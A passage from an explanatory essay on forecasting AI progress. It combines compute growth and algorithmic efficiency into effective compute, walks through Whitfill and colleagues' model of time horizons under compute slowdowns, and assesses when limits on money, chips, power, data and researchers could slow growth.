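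Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. A developer that already uses transformers might, over several years, increase its compute from the first row of the table to the second without changing its methods. Its algorithmic gain would appear to rise from 7x to 340x when measured against an LSTM, but would not change when measured against the transformer it started with. Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a series of modern transformers is trained with steadily increasing compute. The measured gain grows 63% a year against an LSTM and 0% against an ordinary transformer.

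Forecasters need to know how much better next year's methods will be than today's, and they can't infer that directly from historical rates. If much of the past gain came from using one invention at ever larger scales, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, even with the same number of researchers. Slower compute growth could also make new inventions harder to find. The transformer's advantage is modest at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a future invention might show no advantage until someone tests it at large scale.

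The evidence for this comes from very small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips of an already old type. Epoch AI points out that the training runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTMs less than that, so applying the results to 2023 compute requires extrapolating by several orders of magnitude. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. That range includes the 22,000x they set out to explain. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

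The experiments are good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but much weaker evidence for the exact share that does. Epoch AI adds that scale dependence can't explain recent improvements in capabilities, which came without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely cause. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data and on tasks for reinforcement learning. Better data might also help more at some scales than others, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its effects.

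### Reinforcement learning, tools and longer thinking

The 2024 estimate and the ablation experiments both cover pretraining only. This omission matters more now that reinforcement learning accounts for most training compute than it did for models released up to 2023. The studies based on test scores include some of the gains made after pretraining, but few developers disclose how much compute they use at that stage, so nobody can reliably calculate how efficiently they use it.

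The available figures for post-training mostly describe single improvements, so they don't give a yearly rate unless we know how often such improvements arrive. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study that found gains of 5x to 30x for individual techniques, and a 2025 estimate that the first reasoning models raised scores on science and mathematics tests as much as using about 10x the training compute would have. Anthropic has published a yearly figure of 3x for post-training, but describes it as informal and gives no reasoning.

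Some of the gain also comes from using more compute when the model answers. OpenAI found that o1 kept getting more accurate on coding problems as it thought for up to 100 times longer. A measure based on training compute counts that improvement but leaves out the extra compute, which is needed for every answer. Software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps raises the same problem. This may not matter much for forecasting when AI can first do a task, but it matters more for estimating how many copies of the system a company could afford to run.

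Epoch AI's article contains the best attempt from 2026 to estimate efficiency gains across all training. Its author guesses that efficiency improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and warns that the answer might change from one day to the next. The guess draws on the studies above and on examples such as gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a broad test of knowledge. If scores on that test rise with pretraining compute as they did among GPT models without reasoning, the gap in scores implies that efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year.

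The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a rough check on the 10x figure. The best models improved by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If training compute grew 4x a year throughout, it would have contributed about 0.23 points a year. Attributing the rest to better algorithms and data gives about 2x a year before April 2024 and about 15x afterwards. Both estimates depend on the effect of compute, which is uncertain, and the second includes any gains from models thinking longer. The acceleration itself is also uncertain, because the same method often found one in simulated data that had none.

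Part of the recent speed may be temporary. As Todd notes, reinforcement learning compute can now grow only about as fast as total training compute. Developers may also have become better at preparing models for the tests researchers use, which would inflate every estimate based on test scores. But another new technique could produce a similar burst of progress, as reasoning did in 2024.

For a forecast, 3x a year is a cautious working estimate. Someone who accepts the results on scale dependence and expects little from post-training could use 2x. The high estimate, 10x, would require developers to keep finding improvements as large as the one from reasoning models roughly every year.

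## Combining the two growth rates

Forecasters combine the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms into one quantity called effective compute. It is the amount of compute a developer would need to match a given model using the methods of a chosen reference year:

effective compute = A × C

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the compute used to train the model and A is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to the reference year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If A is 1 in 2019, it is 700 in 2026, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 counts as 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

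Because A and C multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year. When growth is measured in orders of magnitude, the two rates add. Growth of 4x is 0.60 orders of magnitude and 3x is 0.48, so effective compute gains 1.08 a year. After two years at this rate, effective compute has grown 144x, or 2.16 orders of magnitude.

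80,000 Hours uses the same two rates. It expects that by around 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4, the same increase as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At 12x a year, this would take just over five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is consistent with the 2028 estimate. More compute would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, and better algorithms would multiply it by another 300.

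Some economists use "effective compute" differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it means the amount of research that AI models can do on a given stock of chips, so its growth rates are not comparable with the 12x figure.

### When multiplying works

Multiplying A by C is correct only if new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some methods save more at larger scales, we can't infer the gain for a frontier model from a 700-fold gain at the level of GPT-2.

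Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative, in which capability depends on the smaller of A and C:

capability = min(A, C) × C

Suppose C stays at 100 while researchers raise A from 50 to 100. Capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If they raise A again to 200, capability stays at 10,000, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. If the developer then doubles its compute to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000.

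Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that the simple product is wrong, which seems too strong because the experiments they rely on used tiny models. Ho and colleagues could not check the result in their comparison of 38 tests, because they had too few models spanning several orders of magnitude of compute. There is a plausible mechanism, though. A transformer compares every token in a text with every other token, so the computation for this step rises with the square of the text's length. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that this overhead makes transformers impractical at low compute and that their advantage appears only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found a transformer already ahead of the older design at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two accounts differ on where the advantage begins, but in both it grows with scale.

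The error of crediting algorithms with gains that depended on compute matters to a forecaster only when the growth of compute changes. The estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress comes from a period when training compute was growing about 4x a year, so it already includes whatever algorithms gained from larger scale. As long as compute keeps growing 4x a year, 12x a year remains a reasonable estimate of the total. If compute growth falls to 1.5x a year, algorithmic progress may also fall below 3x.

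### Why slower compute growth would slow algorithms

Scale dependence is one reason the two rates are linked. Another is that researchers need compute to find and test new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team behind *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply discover them in small models and scale them up. Todd adds that with enough compute, researchers can search for better algorithms by brute force.

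The link may be weaker in future than in the past. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year. A developer whose compute had stopped growing would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups do now. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale-dependent methods as only weak evidence against using past rates to predict future algorithmic progress.

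So a forecaster has to decide how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed. At one extreme, algorithms keep improving 3x a year. At the other, their rate of improvement falls in the same proportion as the growth of compute.

### A model in which progress is proportional to compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an argument for the proportional case. It forecasts time horizons, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures mainly on software tasks. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) clarifies that this doesn't necessarily mean the AI can work on its own for two hours.

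Their model begins with an equation for what AI can do:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, and F can be any smooth function. The equation treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, so the same doubts about scale apply to it.

Next comes an equation for algorithmic research, adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

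The left side is how much algorithmic efficiency rises per unit of time, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E is research compute, the compute spent on experiments. The positive constant λ determines how much discovery speeds up when research compute increases. Doubling E doubles the pace of discovery if λ is 1 and raises it by about 41% if λ is 0.5.

The constant β, also positive, represents ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, doubling efficiency, A, would double the yearly improvement, and a fixed amount of research would therefore sustain steady percentage growth. Because β is positive, doubling A less than doubles the yearly improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

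Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. That requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

where the growth rates are logarithmic, such as orders of magnitude a year. The model tends towards this balance. If algorithms improve faster than the formula allows, ideas get harder to find faster than extra research compute can make up for, and progress slows until the two match.

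If research compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, λ/β is log 3 ÷ log 4, or about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 because they assume that algorithms and research inputs have both grown 3x a year. If algorithms instead improved 10x a year with the same growth in inputs, the value would be about 2.1. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes estimates of research productivity uncertain too.

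The last step combines the two equations. Whitfill and colleagues write s for the sensitivity of the time horizon to compute (in their notation, a partial derivative), and estimate it at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training compute and research compute each stay a fixed share of all research and development compute, then

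growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research and development compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if s is 0.454 and λ/β is 0.95, a value taken from an estimate for OpenAI, the time horizon doubles about every seven months when compute grows 4x a year and about every 23 months when compute grows 1.5x a year.

### Assumptions behind the model

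Using fixed shares is a simplification, but Whitfill and colleagues show that it causes no error if training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, or if their shares match their relative effects on progress. They consider both conditions plausible, but the one about shares conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to things other than final training runs. The growth rates may not be exactly equal either. If training compute grew 4.2x a year and research compute 3x, the simplified formula would underestimate progress by about 11%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

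They also ignore the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust to a new rate of compute growth, on the grounds that the gap between its current and long-run rates halves within months. This is reasonable while compute grows quickly. If λ is 1, the gap halves roughly every six months when research compute grows 4x a year, but only every 20 months when it grows 1.5x a year. Algorithms would therefore keep improving faster than the long-run formula predicts for several years after compute growth slows.

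The most debatable assumption is that research compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers speed up AI progress without additional chips. Their forecasts would no longer apply if one occurred.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so more researchers could make up for less compute. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, the two became strong complements, so extra researchers achieved little without extra compute. Only the second result supports a model with compute as the sole input, and the data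 were too limited to decide between the two results.

### Adding researchers

Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that includes researchers' labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The constant α is the weight on labour, and 1 − α is the weight on research compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates. If α is 0.67, as estimated for OpenAI, and staff grows 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of compute in this model would reduce the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

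The difference is small even though labour has two-thirds of the weight, because compute affects progress through both training runs and experiments, while human researchers affect only the search for better algorithms. If companies hired more slowly when compute slowed, the full 50% would apply again. Slower hiring seems plausible, because the same investment pays for both compute and researchers.

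The rate of hiring is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew 2x to 3x a year in recent years, well above 1.6x. Growth that fast would make algorithms less dependent on compute while it lasted.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model. If developers train models of different sizes with the same algorithms, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line, and its slope should not depend on which algorithms they use.

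They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test. The slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

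The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The ratio of data to parameters therefore varied with model size, whereas the developers of the models METR tracks probably kept it closer to constant. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues calculated the least compute needed to reach each model's prediction error at the best ratio. This raised the R² to 0.949.

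The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. They point out that other models could also predict a straight line. More importantly, the test covers only the relationship between training compute and time horizon. It doesn't show that research compute drives algorithmic progress, the assumption that makes a compute slowdown delay AI progress so much.

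Some flattening also remained after the correction. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it in their forecast, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing even slightly, the straight-line forecast underestimates the effect of a slowdown.

They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress, by subtracting the contribution of training compute from the growth of time horizons. The result, which includes post-training, was about 3.5x a year, close to the estimate of 3x. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x, so it doesn't rule out the higher estimates.

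### The projected delay

Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast by dividing the past growth of OpenAI's time horizons by the past growth of its compute, then multiplying the ratio by the company's expected future compute growth. They took OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030 from a September 2025 news report, assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and held growth constant after 2030. On these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

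The slowdown moves the projected date for AI completing one-month tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date is seven years later than a simple extrapolation would suggest. The delay is longer because an AI's time horizon is shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so more of the growth to one month happens after compute growth has slowed.

The same applies to any milestone that requires more effective compute. Suppose growth continues at 1.08 orders of magnitude a year for two more years and then falls to 0.32. A milestone three orders of magnitude away arrives about two years later than it would have without the slowdown, and one four orders away arrives about four years later. So a forecaster who thinks AGI needs only slightly more effective compute than developers will have before the slowdown should expect a much shorter delay than one who thinks it needs far more.

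Developments in 2026 have made several inputs to this projection out of date. The seven-month doubling time, for example, is too long for recent models. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. It also reports that by September 2026, leading models had time horizons of over 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%.

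A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take until late 2027 at four months each, or until the second half of 2028 at seven. Both dates are earlier than 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for the case without a slowdown. If compute keeps growing quickly until 2028, most of the projected four-year delay to this milestone disappears. Longer tasks and higher success rates could still face long delays.

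The faster doubling is also a problem for the model. Going from seven months to four is a 75% increase in the growth rate. If progress is proportional to compute growth, compute that had been growing 4x a year would have had to speed up to about 11x. But OpenAI's figures show the power of its data centres only about tripling each year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's conversion to computing power gives about fourfold growth. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation for the extra speed, but the model doesn't account separately for a new training method. The faster doubling also weakens Whitfill and colleagues' argument that s is constant, which relied on the steady growth of time horizons.

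OpenAI's spending plans are also more than a year old, so anyone repeating the projection should use newer ones. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool that converts any projection of future compute into a projection of time horizons. Treating all research compute as compute for experiments is also becoming less accurate, because research companies have begun using their compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

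### How long two years' progress would take

The table shows how long developers would need to gain 2.16 orders of magnitude of effective compute if compute growth fell from 4x to 1.5x a year, the slower rate Todd considers possible. At the current rate, this gain takes two years.

| What happens | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Orders of magnitude, per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
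| Compute does not slow | 3x | 12x | 1.08 | 2 years |
| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 3x | 4.5x | 0.65 | 3.3 years |
| Both slow, research workforce keeps growing | 1.9x | 2.8x | 0.45 | 4.8 years |
| Both slow in proportion | 1.38x | 2.07x | 0.32 | 6.8 years |

In the proportional case, compute growth falls from 0.60 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, about 29% of its former rate. Algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, from 0.48 to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and the latter is equivalent to 1.38x a year. The growing-workforce case uses the version of the model that includes labour, with α at 0.67 and staff growing 1.6x a year. It sets λ/β at about 1.4 so that algorithms improve 3x a year before the slowdown.

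These results fall within Todd's estimates. The two cases where hiring doesn't slow give 3.3 to 4.8 years, compared with his three to five. The proportional case gives 6.8 years, compared with his five to seven for a slowdown in both compute and hiring. The agreement shows what he has to assume about algorithms to get his estimates, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because the calculation starts from his growth rates.

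The 6.8 years is the long-run result, and progress would probably be faster in the first few years after a slowdown. If λ is 1, algorithms would still be improving about 1.8x a year one year after compute slowed, and about 1.6x a year after two. Progress that would have taken two years at the earlier pace would then take about 5.6 years. The next two years' worth would take longer, because most of the benefit of the earlier growth would be gone.

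The current rate of algorithmic progress matters only if algorithmic progress slows by a smaller fraction than compute growth. If it doesn't slow at all, two years' progress takes 3.8 years when algorithms improve 2x a year and 2.7 years when they improve 10x, because faster algorithms make up a larger share of the total. If it slows in proportion to compute growth, two years' progress takes 6.8 years at either rate, since everything slows by the same fraction. How strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute therefore affects the estimated delay more than whether algorithms improve 2x or 10x a year.

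## Estimating when the fast growth will end

Training compute has grown about 4x a year because developers have had more money, chips and electricity every year. Any of these could run short, but a shortage would probably slow growth instead of stopping it. A forecaster needs to estimate when each shortage will start to slow growth and how fast compute could still grow afterwards. Most estimates put the first serious shortages between 2027 and the early 2030s.

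### Money

Todd estimates for 80,000 Hours that the largest training run possible around 2028 would cost about $6 billion and use a cluster of chips that costs about $60 billion. Several companies can afford that. A cluster 100 times as powerful would cost $6 trillion at the same prices. If computing power grew 4x a year, reaching that level would take 3.3 years. If compute per dollar also improved 1.4x a year, the cluster would cost about $2 trillion in 2031.

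AI revenue might cover the cost of the cluster. Todd puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $100 billion a year in October 2026. It grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. To reach $2 trillion by 2031, it would have to grow just under 2x a year, which is much slower than its recent growth. But companies also have to pay staff and serve customers out of that revenue, and they have to order the cluster years before the revenue arrives.

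For now, most of the money comes from a few large cloud companies, whose spending has grown faster than their income. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their combined capital spending grew about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. According to the investment site Advisor Perspectives (2026), it did so in the second quarter. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle's spending had already exceeded its operating cash, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

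These companies are still very profitable and can borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that their capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Even the high estimate for 2027 therefore implies growth of about 60%, slightly below the trend.

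Spending has not slowed yet. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. But investors have become less comfortable with it. After Alphabet reported slower advertising growth and kept its spending plans unchanged, its shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

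If investors refused to cover the gap, capital spending could grow only as fast as operating cash, at about 23% a year. With compute per dollar improving 1.4x a year, annual purchases of new compute would grow about 1.7x a year. This slowdown could happen as early as 2027. But people who expected restraint in 2026 were wrong, as analysts' average forecast for that year's AI spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

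### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer. In September 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, from planning a project to using its results. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

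Edelman and Ho think longer lead times will slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Investors will instead pay for a smaller increase, see whether it makes money, and then decide about the next. For example, they estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

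Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so one extra year per tenfold increase adds only about 1.8 years. The delay reaches five years only if the delays from successive rounds of building accumulate, as they would if a developer finished one round before starting the next. In the table's example, each round multiplies the stock of compute by 4.8, which takes two years at 2.2x a year, and the rounds then get longer by one year per tenfold increase.

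| Stock at end of round | Finished if every round takes 2 years | Length as lead times grow | Finished as lead times grow | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | 2.7 years | early 2028 | 1.8x |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | 3.4 years | mid-2031 | 1.6x |
| $1.7 trillion | mid-2031 | 4.1 years | mid-2035 | 1.5x |

In this example the stock passes $1 trillion in 2034 instead of late 2030. The date depends heavily on the lead times. Edelman and Ho also mention increases of eight months and four months per tenfold step, which would bring the date forward to early 2033 and the end of 2031, respectively.

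Edelman and Ho list several reasons they could be wrong. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more usual. Investors might commit before a product is on sale if there were better tests of AI's economic value, and companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. Developers can also shift compute from other uses to training, which Edelman and Ho thought could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two.

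So far, the leading developers have not slowed down. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, both faster than the 2.2x in the example. But both companies mostly rent their compute, so long construction times affect their suppliers first. One small sign of this in Fitzgerald's figures is that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

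### Chips

Chip manufacturing capacity limits how fast AI compute can grow in the short run, however much companies spend. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones, so production of AI chips could grow much faster than total chip production by taking capacity from phone chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now use around half of that advanced capacity, which leaves room for only one more doubling this way.

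By a rough calculation, AI could run out of room to take a larger share of advanced chip factory capacity by spring 2028. The computing power of new AI chips has been growing about 2.5x a year. If better chips account for 1.3x of this, AI's use of factory capacity is growing 1.9x a year. If total advanced capacity grows 1.2x a year, AI's share rises 1.6x a year and would go from half to all of it in about 18 months. Phone makers will still want some of it, so capacity should become tight sooner.

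After that, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. These depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks it possible that ASML, even at full stretch, could support growth in chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve 30% a year, then

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

and compute grows about 1.5x a year, as in the examples used so far. The 20% is not a company forecast. Todd bases it on remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor analysis firm, and notes that the AI Futures Project's forecast is similar.

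Todd also gives the main reason to doubt this limit, which is that customers with trillions of dollars in AI revenue at stake could pay for a much faster expansion. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years was only $150 billion, less than the four largest cloud companies spent in the third quarter of 2026. But Edelman and Ho put the lead time for a new factory at four to five years, so a decision in 2027 to build more factories would produce few extra chips before 2031. More money could shorten a chip shortage that begins in 2028, but probably couldn't prevent it.

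### Power

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, and concluded that electricity would probably be the first limit. Its estimate starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size expected by 2030 on that trend, is 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed per calculation by a factor of 4 and 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2, and runs three times as long would spread the work over more time. That gives

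5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

times as much power, or about 6 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a higher figure of about 10 gigawatts. It does not expect runs to get much longer, which is probably part of the reason.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in July 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. The capacity of the largest data centre would have to grow 1.5x to 1.7x a year to reach 6 to 10 gigawatts by mid-2030, which is well below the recent growth rate. A developer can also split a training run between sites on different electricity grids.

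Electricity supply is a harder problem for the industry as a whole. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40% or more, which would require many new power plants. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use.

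Developers can afford to pay more for power, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. Todd thinks they could pay two or three times the current price. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that companies could add gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, for about 40% of the cost of the chips it would supply. Local opposition and a shortage of skilled workers could still delay construction. Power constraints look more likely to raise costs and delay particular sites than to determine the overall growth rate before 2030.

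### Data

Developers may run out of human writing before they run out of chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) how much text a large pretraining run needs. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the best ratio is k tokens per parameter, then

D = √(k × C ÷ 6)

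Meta found a ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter for Llama 3. Networks that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token might need a ratio six times as high, so Nesov uses 240. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which he expects to be possible in 2028, would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that there are 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens of public human-written text. Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss, but the largest datasets they had disclosed by early 2025 contained only 36 to 40 trillion tokens.

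Running out of human text would matter more if developers still relied mainly on it. *AI in 2030* notes that images, video and audio might expand the data supply tenfold or more, though models may learn less from them. Reinforcement learning also needs very little human data. DeepSeek is estimated to have used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions more during that training. A shortage of text therefore limits one way of using compute, but the shift to reinforcement learning suggests that developers have found another.

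### Researchers

The supply of researchers is the limit whose timing is hardest to estimate. 80,000 Hours suggests that the workforce may have to double every one to three years to sustain the current pace of discovery, and expects workforce growth to slow in the early 2030s. The exact doubling time makes a large difference. A company with 3,000 employees in 2025 would have 96,000 by 2035 if it doubled every two years, about the size of a large technology company. If it doubled every year, it would have about 3 million.

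Companies can widen the talent pool by recruiting from physics, mathematics and software engineering, or they can use AI to do some of the research. The early 2030s estimate is a guess based on how fast companies have hired, and nobody has measured how many suitable people remain.

### How Epoch AI's projections have held up

Most of what has happened since Epoch AI published its two studies supports its view that fast growth could continue for several years. The table compares some of the studies' projections with later figures.

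| Quantity | Projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3x a year (2025) | 4.7x in 2025, 5.5x a year in 2026 |
| Installed AI chips, by computing power | 2.3x a year (2025) | 2.6x to 3x a year |
| Power at the largest site | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 (2024) | 1.1 gigawatts in July 2026 |
| Length of training runs | 3x longer by 2030 (2024) | Stable at about two months (2025) |
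| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 (2024) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest known |

Training compute would have to grow only about 3x a year from the largest known run in 2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's separate estimates for chips and data would also allow a run of that size. But the studies are mainly about whether growth is feasible. Both treat investors' willingness to pay as a major uncertainty, and *AI in 2030* finds evidence of committed spending only up to 2028.

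The studies differ on the length of training runs, and the later one's argument is better. A developer that trains for too long risks being overtaken by a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Run length therefore tends to settle where more training is no longer worth the wait.

### Gains that can happen only once

Longer training runs are one of several sources of growth that developers will use up. While such a gain is under way, it looks like part of the trend. For instance, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's peak speed. If developers make the change over two years, it multiplies the growth factor by about 1.4 in each of those years and contributes nothing in the third. They can halve the number of bits again, but only a few times before each number holds too little information.

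Training compute also grows because AI takes a rising share of chip production and because a single training run uses a rising share of existing AI chips. *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, put the second share at about 2.5%. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated that the best-resourced company might have 33% of US AI data centre capacity and devote 80% of it to one run, which makes the practical maximum about 26%. If training runs grow 4x a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5x, the share rises 1.6x a year and reaches the maximum around 2030. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the stock of chips.

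The frontier companies' compute can also grow faster than the world's total only until they use all of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's compute in 2025. Using all of it would therefore multiply their combined compute by only three to five, on top of any growth in the total.

Reinforcement learning's rise from a tiny share of training compute to most of it has probably produced the largest recent gain of this kind. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Reinforcement learning compute then grows 800-fold in those two years, but can grow at most 32-fold in the next two, even if developers stop pretraining altogether.

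A forecaster who extends 2024–2026 progress in a straight line therefore assumes that something else will replace this gain. Todd expects a replacement, but nobody can predict what the next method will be or how much room it will have to grow.

### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that reinforcement learning was already a poor way to turn compute into ability. He argues that most of its gains come from letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning. Unlike a training run, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Because he also thinks the growth of pretraining has stalled, he concludes that extra compute will bring less progress than people expected. He expects some further gains in 2026 as reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining, then an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

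Progress in 2026 was faster than one might expect from this argument. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had solved nearly all of it by September. If Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger pretraining run, pretraining had not stalled permanently.

Neither result refutes Ord, because he did not expect the slowdown before 2027. Test scores also don't show the costs that worry him. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's statement that its models produced over 100 billion tokens, equivalent to about a thousand years of human thought, while solving one famous mathematical problem. If progress increasingly depends on spending like that, Ord's argument is stronger as a warning about the cost of AGI than as a prediction of when AI could first do a given task.

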